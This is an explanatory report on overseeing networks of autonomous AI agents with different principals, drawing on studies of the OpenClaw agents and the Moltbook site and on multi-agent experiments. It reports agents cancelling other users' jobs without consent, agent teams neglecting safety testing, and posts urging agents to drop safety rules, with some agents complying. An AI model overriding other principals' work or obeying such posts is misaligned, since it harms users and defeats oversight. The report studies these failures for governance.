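# Multi-stakeholder oversight and layered trust for networks of autonomous AI agents

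## Agents that act for many different people

In multi-stakeholder oversight, companies, users, technical experts, civil society and governments each hold a defined share of the power to supervise something. Layered trust means relying on an AI agent on the basis of several separate checks: who the agent is, who authorised it, how it has behaved before, what limits bind it, and who pays if it does harm. Both ideas apply to networks in which large numbers of people each send out their own agent, and the agents meet in places that no single company or government controls.

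An agent here is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions, using tools or services, to carry out a task. Most current agents contain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the loop that separates an agent from a plain chatbot. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

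An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that gives it its authority. The deployer is whoever puts the agent into operation. Someone who installs an agent on her own laptop is both, but when a customer uses a travel company's booking assistant, the customer is a principal and the company is the deployer.

When a person delegates a task to an agent, she names a result and grants some authority, and the agent chooses the actions. If she used a tool such as a flight-booking website, she would make every choice herself. Her instruction will never cover everything, so the agent fills the gaps. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes a plain-text request to a booking agent. The request leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills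 in the usual values, those of an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

The example also contains a delegation chain, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and that agent passes it on to others. Firms have long managed such chains among human employees, and Reid and colleagues think much of that practice carries over to agents, such as giving each role the fewest permissions it needs. Some of it doesn't, because the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit won't deter an agent, an agent's identity may last only minutes, and a design flaw is present in every running copy.

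### Who can give orders to the whole

Consider an insurer that runs five agents to process claims. It sets each agent's objective and permissions, keeps all the logs and can switch everything off. If two of the agents work against each other, a manager can change either one.

When a million people each run an agent, each person is a principal who can instruct only their own agent. Two agents can conflict without either malfunctioning. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both be doing their jobs when they fail to agree on a price, and they have no shared manager who could tell one to give way. No one is clearly responsible for a fault that appears only in the combined behaviour of thousands of agents. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how this separation between principals affects outcomes.

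Reid and colleagues sort the cases between these extremes by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents in an interaction.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Trust between principals | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | By provenance | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a mediator whose terms they accept | Mediated | Each organisation for its own agents, plus the shared framework |
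| Open environments | No central authority; some participants adopt voluntary standards | Verified or absent | Each organisation for its own agents, plus collective action |

Trust by provenance is easy because the organisation deployed the agent itself and knows where it came from. Mediated trust depends on a third party, such as a marketplace operator, to vouch for the participants and hold them to its terms. Reid and colleagues compare mediated trust to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

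In an open environment, deployers start from distrust because they may not know whose agent they are dealing with, or even whether it is an agent. Good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness, since a hostile counterparty (the person, service or agent on the other side) can behave well until the stakes are high enough. Reid and colleagues see two workable responses for anyone who still wants to operate there. One is to limit an agent's tools and tasks until it can do little damage. The other is polycentric governance, in which several independent centres each take on a limited task, such as keeping a registry of identities or a record of past conduct. They judge the infrastructure for this to be "largely immature".

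An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, regardless of their abilities. It can also enter one by accident. For example, a company may believe it runs a closed system for human customers, and then a customer connects their own agent, which the company does not govern.

The scheme fits a network of private individuals imperfectly. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, and they do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. The tiers still apply, since they depend only on what rules the two sides share. The advice applies less well, because much of it assumes a deployer with staff who assess risks before anything goes live. Reid and colleagues point out that a consumer can approve her own use on the spot.

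### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Consumers' agents have already interacted in large numbers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began the project now called OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend experiment in relaying WhatsApp messages. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew into a free personal agent and was renamed from ClawdBot to Moltbot and then, on 30 January 2026, to OpenClaw. The software runs on the user's machine and stores its data there. It connects to fifteen or more messaging services and works with language models from several companies. Users don't reach their agents through a central server, so no single switch controls all OpenClaw agents. Users add abilities by installing "skills", files of instructions that other people have written and shared.

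Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht opened at the end of January 2026, is a Reddit-style discussion site meant for agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The agent installs the Moltbook skill and registers with one request that requires no proof of identity. A human then confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The skill adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw runs at intervals. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a page of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Weidener and colleagues put the interval at about four hours.

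An agent on Moltbook therefore takes instructions both from files its owner controls and from the site itself. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the site for a week. Among agents with the same model and settings, changing only the personality file increased the average length of a contribution from 9 words to 261. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared successive versions of Moltbook's own instruction files with what agents did, and found that hard limits changed behaviour at once, while general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. After a March redesign of the checklist, daily posts halved.

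So Moltbook's operator could influence the agents as a group without having authority over any of their owners. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of harmful posts on the site, uses the term "delegated agency" for this arrangement, in which people write the files that shape each agent, but the agents' exchanges can still produce outcomes that no single person controls.

The number of agents and people who took part is less certain than the headlines implied. Within days of the launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it contained about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. These are owner accounts, and one person may hold several, so 17,000 is an estimate of the number of people, though later reports usually treat it as a count. The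 1.5 million figure is less reliable, because anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. This also made Moltbook vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence or escape a bad record.

Activity is easier to count. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected posts and comments from 184,909 agents between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. They estimate that about 12% of registered agents were active, but this figure is rough because it relies on the claimed total of 1.5 million. A picture of the site's homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than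 2.8 million agents, which would put the share under 7%.

A count of active accounts also doesn't show how many acted without a human prompting them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the site's first two months, says its data cannot settle the question. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate this from the timing of posts, reasoning that an agent left to its heartbeat should post at regular intervals and that human prompting should make them less regular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3% of the accounts, which Li interprets as autonomous, and above 1 for 54.8%, which Li interprets as human-influenced.

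These percentages are only a rough indication. If the checklist makes posting optional, as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe, an agent that nobody prompts may also post irregularly. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the wording of posts and in owners' profiles, but neither was associated with the timing. A 44-hour shutdown after the security breach provides better support. Every owner had to reconnect by hand afterwards, and accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if their owners were paying closer attention.

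Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook, as Sobhan reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026). It did not disclose the price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), and it took Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research division. A spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) singled out the founders' "always-on directory" as a way of connecting agents. The purchase gave one large company control of the site where the agents met, though the agents stayed on their owners' machines.

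That makes Moltbook an awkward fit for the three tiers. Its operator sets terms, as in federated governance, and Reid and colleagues use it as an example in their chapter on that tier. But in its first weeks the operator vouched for almost nothing, so a participant would have been wise to treat every other account as a stranger, as in an open environment.

### What oversight and trust mean here

Oversight of an agent consists of four tasks: seeing what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, stopping it if not, and correcting the damage or its cause. In the insurer's case one organisation holds all four, while on Moltbook they were divided among several parties. An owner could disconnect her own agent. The operator could delete posts and, after the breach, cancel every agent's login, but it had no access to anyone's laptop. Outside researchers alerted the operator to the flaw in the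 database. Oversight becomes multi-stakeholder when the parties agree which of them holds which of these powers, and over what. Adding more observers is not enough, because several parties can see a problem without any of them having the authority to act.

Trust is a decision to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is the quality that would justify that decision. People can rely on someone who isn't trustworthy or refuse to rely on someone who is. Moltbook's ownership check shows why a single test is a poor basis for trust. An email and a post on X could establish, at most, that somebody had claimed an agent, not that the agent was an AI, that its owner had approved a particular message, or that its next message would be harmless.

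In layered trust, separate checks support separate claims about an agent, and anyone relying on it can see which claims are supported. One check must also be able to fail without the others failing. Moltbook stored each agent's login key, ownership token and verification code in the same database record, so the open database that Wiz found exposed all three.

### Ana's trip

In a hypothetical example, Ana wants to take a trip and lets her personal agent spend up to 600 euros on it. Her agent hires a search agent that another company runs. The search agent finds a suitable hotel and deals with the agent that handles the hotel's bookings.

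Ana is the principal, and the delegation chain runs from her to her own agent and then to the search agent. The search company is the deployer of the search agent, which also works for many other customers. The hotel's agent is outside the chain. Its principal is the hotel, and it is the counterparty in the booking. Ana set the limit of 600 euros with her own agent. She has never dealt with the hotel, and the hotel's agent interacts only with the search agent.

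## What goes wrong when every user has a separate agent

Before Ana uses her personal agent, the company behind it can test whether it keeps to a 600-euro limit, ignores scams and reports truthfully on what it booked. Such tests usually examine one agent at a time. Suppose the hotel has three rooms left and the agents of forty other travellers try to book them on the same evening. How the travellers fare will depend on whether the agents hold rooms they won't use, undo one another's bookings, or all rush to the same second hotel when the first fills up. A test with a single agent can't reveal these problems, so they can occur even if every agent has passed.

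### One agent for everyone, or one each

Most experiments on groups of agents give the whole group one goal, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen gave each agent its own user in *Worse Together* (2026). They built 77 scenarios in four environments, each with a resource too small to satisfy everyone, and ran them on up to five models: two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. A current model could handle any one of the requests, so poor results would point to a failure of coordination.

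In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for an executive review on Monday, while another says Friday is fine. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the highest achievable value. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could talk 30%, and silent teams 7%. With Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

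Larger teams did worse, largely because most of their members did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. The jobs started automatically, so an idle agent left its user's jobs drawing on the budget alongside everyone else's, and much of the money went on work that never finished. (The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.)

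The control tool let any agent cancel any job, and some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so an overseer who watched only total output would have counted the takeovers as an improvement.

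The other three environments produced smaller or different gaps. The table gives the results for the two Claude models, and the measure differs from row to row.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team with messages | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: value of code released | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
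| Clinic, scattered facts: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders and trips: one user's request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the merge queue, four developers' agents share one or two machines that test code, and not all of the code can be tested before the release deadline. Coordinators almost always put the more valuable change first, but teams did so for fewer than half of the pairs of changes they merged.

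The clinic is fully booked, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. For example, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic. His clinic wants a blood test on the day he starts any such medicine, but neither call sounds urgent on its own. When the facts were split across calls, teams trailed coordinators by 8 to 36 percentage points for all five models. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap fell below 5 points for three of the models.

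A lack of shared information partly explains the cases that Sonnet 5 teams missed, but it explains few of Opus 5's. In more than half of Sonnet 5's missed cases, no agent ever held all the facts. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had every fact by the end of the morning, and the patient still had no appointment in time. Opus 5 teams also did better without messages than with them (81% against 70% on the runs that both completed). Teams without messages could still read the shared patient notes, which explains why they did not collapse as they had in the budget task, but not why they did better.

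Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios during development for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could solve about 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of coordination, but it favours the coordinator, so the size of the clinic gap is not an estimate of what a real clinic would lose.

In the last environment, 4 to 16 people's assistants fill one food order or book one trip. One person makes an explicit request, and the test is whether the final order respects it. For example, a man with coeliac disease asks the group not to spend a tight budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain sides will do. Coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as teams. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But a message reaches an agent only at its next turn, and in just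 47–67% of cases the agent had the request in view when it ordered. Someone reviewing the sender's agent or a log of sent messages would find nothing wrong.

### Why the remedies did not travel

In the budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Every version of the lead beat the leaderless Claude teams at every team size. In teams of four and eight, a lead instructed to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator. That comparison is not quite fair, because the lead's brief was to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's was only to do its best for everyone.

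In the hardest merge-queue scenario, when teams had no written guidance, adding a lead cut the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38% of the best plan and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. Results rose to about 95% when the lead and the agents also had the release manager's order of priorities and the lead immediately dropped the last item. But Opus 5 agents who knew the order reached 97% without a lead. Each figure is based on about five runs, but the results suggest that the teams needed a ranking of priorities more than they needed a lead.

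For group orders, giving a lead agent sole control of the checkout worked about as well as changing nothing. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with nothing changed and 47.4% succeeded with a lead. A lead that hasn't read its messages can order too early, just like any other agent. When the platform instead blocked each order until the ordering agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded with Opus 5. With Sonnet 5, 62% succeeded, compared with 30% when nothing was changed.

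Explicit procedures worked best in the clinic. Three instructions told every agent not to offer an urgent patient only a place on a waiting list, to act on news that arrives through a relative, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both models then did better than coordinators that had not received the instructions. Written rules helped less with group orders. House rules against changing another person's items without asking raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Even with these rules, more than 90% of the edits that spoiled a request by changing another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

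So each remedy fixed a different fault: no ranking in the budget task, reluctance to move routine patients in the clinic, and unread messages at the checkout. Somebody had to study records from the whole group to choose the right remedy. No single user in these scenarios could have chosen it from their own agent's history.

### What a coordinator would know and control

The coordinator got good results, but it also had access that the separate agents lacked. In the dinner scenario, it could open all four colleagues' health notes, while a separate assistant could open only its own user's. Paliskara and colleagues did not measure this loss of privacy. They also did not test what happens when a coordinator favours one user, or when an attacker takes it over and gains control of everyone's affairs at once.

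They also did not measure the drawbacks of concentrated power, though their own instructions illustrate them. In one version of the budget task, only the lead could change any job, and its brief described giving a researcher nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome". A laboratory director can decide whose work matters most, but strangers have no one in that role, and in the experiment the researchers themselves had assigned a value to each job. A coordinator for Ana and forty other travellers would need a rule for deciding who gets a room, and the travellers might reasonably refuse to accept a rule from a company they hadn't chosen.

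In an open environment, the coordinator is best treated as a benchmark for how much a group loses when its members act separately. This comparison does not settle whether the group should hand its decisions to anyone. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a team lead will be available in systems that arise on their own.

### Similar models make the same choice

Agents can also fail together without communicating or interfering with one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 copies of a small GPT-5.4 model commuted daily on two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average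 was 64 minutes. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road and the average rose to 95 minutes.

The agents reasoned, plausibly, that they should stay put because others were about to rush to the nearly empty road. Because they all reasoned this way, the road stayed nearly empty. The journey took 95.2 minutes for the 47 agents on one road and 24.8 minutes for the 3 on the other. Any of the 47 could have moved alone and arrived in 26.4 minutes (20 + 80 × 4/50). The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the extended runs, even though the agents repeatedly experienced the slow road.

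The instructions may have encouraged this, because every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react. The full lock-in also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted in the same direction without settling on one road, and lost only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. GPT-5.4 didn't lock in when the researchers let it reason first, but the newer GPT-6 Luna locked in at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning.

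Human groups stayed near an even split. In twelve groups of 20 people, the average was about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly cancelled out. Among 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the crowding to the tendency of copies of the same model to make the same decision when they read the same message. They did not test groups that mixed different models, so the idea that variety among suppliers would protect a network remains a guess.

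The same three researchers found that good news can have a similar effect. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to run on either of two servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. In the final round nine jobs remained. The recovered server could take six and the other server could take two, so eight could finish. All nine agents saw the same accurate record that the recovered server was working. With four of the five models, the agents sent all or nearly all the jobs there and finished about six, leaving the other server idle or nearly idle. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they favoured the smaller server and finished about five.

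An agent that joined eight others at the recovered server had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at the idle server. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not spread the agents out across the servers. Giving every agent a different random number, with no hint about what to do with it, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6.0 to 7.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini. It made little difference for two other models. In another test with GPT-6.1 Sol, groups of nine agents finished 5.1 jobs on average when all the agents got the same number and 7.3 when each got a different one. With all the groups pooled, the share of jobs sent to each server was almost the same in both conditions.

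This last comparison is the clearest evidence in either study that tests of single agents are not enough. An evaluator who tested the model on each number separately would get the same answers however the numbers were later assigned to groups, but the number of jobs lost depends on which agents in a group share an input. Nine agents that choose randomly and independently can average at most 7.4 jobs, so finishing eight every time requires someone or something to assign the places. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI for this, but have not tested one.

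### When the agents share an employer

Even without conflicting interests or scarce supplies, agents may fail to look after the result together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents with a single employer and a single set of goals. In the main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It can't meet both targets, so the agents must choose how far to favour safety. Either one agent does all the work, or a manager splits it among eight coders.

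With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither a model's solo performance nor its performance on another team task would have predicted these results.

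Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coders who each owned one module were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they discovered that it missed patients. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically account for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

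The researchers tried several obvious remedies that proved unreliable: having agents review one another's code, having them review it specifically for safety, opening a group chat, and telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility. The most consistent results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for the whole system.

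That authority is hard to transfer to a network of agents with different principals. A safety lead that rewrites another coder's module is doing its job, because one employer owns all the modules. In the budget task, an agent that changed another user's work in the same way was committing a takeover. No one in Ana's booking could give the search agent power over the hotel's agent. The finding that unassigned tasks tend to go undone, even among agents with the same goals, does carry over. Separate principals would have to agree on who is responsible for such a task and how far that agent's power extends.

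### Warnings between agents on Moltbook

Perhaps agents could police one another informally. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for signs of this in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook. They found instruction words such as "run", "use" or "should" in 18.4% of posts. Replies to these posts contained warnings more often than replies to other posts, and few replies to either group were abusive. Manik and Wang see this as a basic form of social regulation.

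The evidence is thin. A keyword search cannot separate a dangerous command from a harmless tip, and a reply containing the word "risky" may not be a warning. Most instructions went unchallenged in any case. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction or held back because of a warning.

A larger study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), looked specifically at attacks, such as posts that urge agents to drop their safety rules. It classified only 7.5% of the replies to attack posts as warnings or reports and 4.9% as compliance, while 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. Attack posts drew about twice as many comments as ordinary posts. Their average score was also six times as high, but that figure deserves little weight. Four posts supply over half of the attack posts' total points, and each has more than 580,000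 points on a site where the researchers counted only 27,269 agents.

A warning also helps only if someone sees it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads, so few would have seen a correction. Other readers might have seen one. Downvotes could have pushed bad posts out of sight, but only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any. Leaked passwords and instructions for attacks stayed up. Informal norms are also easy to fake. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of the agents, including one operation that posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. Anyone able to do that could bury honest warnings or post false ones about a rival.

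Warnings between agents can help with noticing and judging a problem, but they are a poor substitute for oversight because they give nobody the power to stop an agent or repair the damage. On Moltbook, they were also too rare to rely on even as an alarm.

### The case for overseeing the whole network

The researchers found the failures in all of these experiments because they could see every agent at once. A commuter whose agent takes the slow road sees only a long journey, and the agent's supplier sees only its own customers. To recognise that thousands of agents are making the same mistake, someone has to combine records that belong to different parties.

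An average journey time can hide who is worse off. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups of 15 GPT agents and 5 people, who were told that some players were AI. The average journey took 71 minutes, compared with 96 in groups made up only of agents. But the people had learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and travelled for 44 minutes while the agents took 80. If users bear the consequences of their agents' choices, those who delegated would have travelled for nearly twice as long as those who chose for themselves.

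Overseeing a network of agents does not require controlling each one. In the road experiment, the researchers immediately changed the agents' behaviour by changing the daily message. When they replaced the warning with plain travel times, nearly all the agents first switched to the other road, and then journey times fell. When only 5 of the 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw travel times, the average journey took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none received it and 95 when all did. Like Moltbook's operator, anyone who publishes information that many agents read can steer them without having authority over them. Such a publisher could therefore help oversee the network, but would also need oversight.

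These experiments were designed to produce shortages, which limits the case for oversight. In the server experiment, the loss disappeared when six jobs remained instead of nine, or when the agents had one more round, although they still all chose the same server. When resources are plentiful, agents can make the same choice without harm, and monitoring them all would reduce privacy for little gain. The case is strongest for scarce resources and for harms to people outside the exchange. Even then, an overseer may need little information. The platform that held back group orders only had to check whether the ordering agent had unread messages, and never had to open anyone's health notes.

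## Which parties can oversee agents, and what each can see and stop

Suppose the company that runs Ana's search agent tells it to hold rooms at four hotels for every customer and release three just before the free-cancellation deadline. Ana gets a room she likes for 540 euros. Marek, who has no agent, calls one of the other hotels, hears that it is full and gives up his trip. That hotel has empty rooms on the night he wanted to stay. Every agent did what its principal or deployer wanted, and none exceeded a spending limit.

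At least nine kinds of party have some view of these agents or some power over them, but none sees the whole problem.

### Who could stop the extra bookings

Ana can read her own agent's record and withdraw the agent's authority at any time. She can't read the search agent's record, because another company runs that agent. She also has little reason to look, since the four holds gave her more options and Marek bore the cost.

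The search company, as deployer, sees far more than any other party, including every hold for every customer. It could end the practice immediately by changing one instruction. But its customers like the choice, and if it stopped alone, it would offer less than its rivals. It also controls only its own agents, so the hotels would still have the same problem with its competitors' agents.

The search agent runs on a language model, probably developed by another company. If the developer hosts the model itself, it may be able to examine the text the model processes, close the search company's account, or retrain the model to object to hoarding. Retraining is powerful but imprecise, because it could change thousands of products at once. The developer would see requests to hold rooms but not whether the rooms later stood empty. If the search company downloaded the model and ran it itself, the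 developer would see nothing.

The hotel is the last party that can refuse before the room is taken. It can demand a deposit or ban an account. But it doesn't know about the holds at the other three hotels, and unless agents identify themselves, it can't tell a careful traveller from a program that holds thousands of rooms.

The operator of a registry, or of the protocol agents use to exchange bookings, could require every hold to carry an identifier that traces back to a responsible company, and could remove offenders from its list. It would know who had registered, but usually little about what they did afterward. Its influence depends on wide adoption, so it has a reason not to be too strict.

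Independent evaluators, insurers and governments are less directly involved in the booking. An evaluator can test the search agent and publish the results, but can't switch anything off. An insurer with many search companies as clients sees claims against all of them and can charge more or refuse cover, but it would never see a claim for Marek's lost weekend. A government can demand records from every company within its jurisdiction and ban the practice. But it usually hears of a problem late, and Ana, the search company and the hotel may be in three different countries.

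Marek knows least of all. A receptionist told him the hotel was full, and nothing in that suggests an agent was involved.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Wants | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own agent's instructions, records and results | Their own agent | Good results for little effort | Other people's agents, and outside agents that theirs hires |
| Model developers | Text sent to models they host | Accounts on their service; some behaviour, through retraining | Wide use and a good reputation | Rivals' models, downloaded copies, and events after the model answers |
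| Deployers | Their agents' work for all customers | Any of their own agents | Satisfied customers and low costs | Other companies' agents |
| Services that agents visit | Requests they receive | Transactions on their own site | Sales and a direct tie to the customer | Agents that pass as people; dealings elsewhere |
| Registry and protocol operators | Registrations and look-ups | A listing, or a message that breaks the format | Wide adoption | Unregistered agents; most conduct after registration |
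| Independent evaluators | Whatever a company opens to them, plus public products | Nothing directly, but they can publish | Access, funding and a name for accuracy | Private systems outside their agreements |
| Insurers | Applications and claims from many clients | Cover, and so some deployments | Premiums that exceed losses | Uninsured agents and harms that nobody claims for |
| Governments | Complaints, and records they demand | Companies and practices under their law | Public safety, economic growth, political support | Foreign companies; faults that spread in seconds |
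| Affected people without an agent | The harm, but seldom its cause | Very little, though they can complain or leave | Fair treatment and redress | Every agent involved |

### Where to put a control

For each way agents can fail together, Reid and colleagues ask who can apply a remedy. It may be the deployer, the parties to a shared agreement, or a wider group that has to build public infrastructure together. Reid and colleagues also separate controls that prevent a failure from those that limit its damage. Both kinds depend on what they call foundational controls, such as identity, logging and shared records.

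A limit on hotel holds could go in any of these places. The search company could restrict itself to one hold per traveller within minutes, but this relies on the party that gains from multiple holds. The hotels and search companies on one booking platform could write the limit into the platform's terms, so that no company would lose customers to a rival by obeying it. To tell that four holds were for the same traveller, the hotels would need a common identifier and a shared record to check it against. That record would also reveal which hotels Ana had considered, so she would have reason to want limits on who could search it.

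The controls that cover the most agents therefore require agreement from the most parties before they can be introduced. Reid and colleagues identify some risks that no existing party is in a position to handle.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Evaluators would see more if a model developer let them work inside the company with access like its staff's. They could then examine internal tests and unreleased models instead of relying on what the developer chose to publish.

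An outside evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. A developer has good reason to keep trade secrets out of a report, but if it could also veto the report or delay it indefinitely, customers and regulators might never hear of a serious fault. Publication would be the evaluator's only power, though that power can be considerable if customers, insurers or governments act on the findings.

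Even full access of this kind would not have exposed the four holds, because the search company wrote that instruction, and access to a developer does not include access to a deployer's records. An evaluator inside one developer could run many copies of that developer's model together and might catch the kind of crowding that Ezaki and colleagues found on simulated roads. But a real network mixes models from several developers with instructions from thousands of deployers, and no single developer could give an evaluator access to all of that.

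### Five tasks and who could do them

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on risks from interacting AI systems, held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American policy research organisation. The resulting memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, sets out five tasks: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. One question at the foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), was which parties were best placed to carry them out. The powers in the table suggest some answers.

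The memo proposes standard agent IDs and registries of models to identify agents. Registry operators can keep the records, but they depend on the services that agents visit. If hotels accept bookings from unidentified agents, few search companies will bother to register.

The memo also calls for evaluations of how agents behave when they interact with other systems, including whether they clash, collude or give in to manipulation. An independent evaluator is better suited to this work than a developer because it can test rival companies' models together and has no product of its own to defend. It would need deployers' help to make the tests realistic. For example, a test of the model alone would have missed the hoarding, which came from the search company's instruction.

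The memo recommends continuous monitoring and automatic containment that work as fast as the agents do. The operator of the place where agents meet is usually in the best position to do this, because it sees both sides of an exchange and can cut a connection within seconds. Deployers know more about why an agent did something, but only for their own agents. Automatic containment will sometimes stop the wrong agent, so anyone harmed by a false alarm, such as a stranded traveller, needs a person to appeal to.

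Reporting is the hardest task to assign. The search company would know about the holds first but least wants to publicise them. Marek has a reason to report them but doesn't know about them. Hotels are a likely source because they could count late cancellations by company, and they could sensibly send the figures to a public body that can demand the search company's records. Outside researchers can also help, as Wiz did when it found Moltbook's open database, but only with systems they can examine.

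The memo's incentives are liability, insurance and procurement standards, so this task falls to governments, insurers and large buyers. For example, a city government buying booking agents for thousands of employees can write a limit on holds into the contract without waiting for a new law.

### Whose permission counts

Ana gave her agent permission to book a hotel room. If the agent also needs the hotel's permission, every service can veto the agents its customers choose to use.

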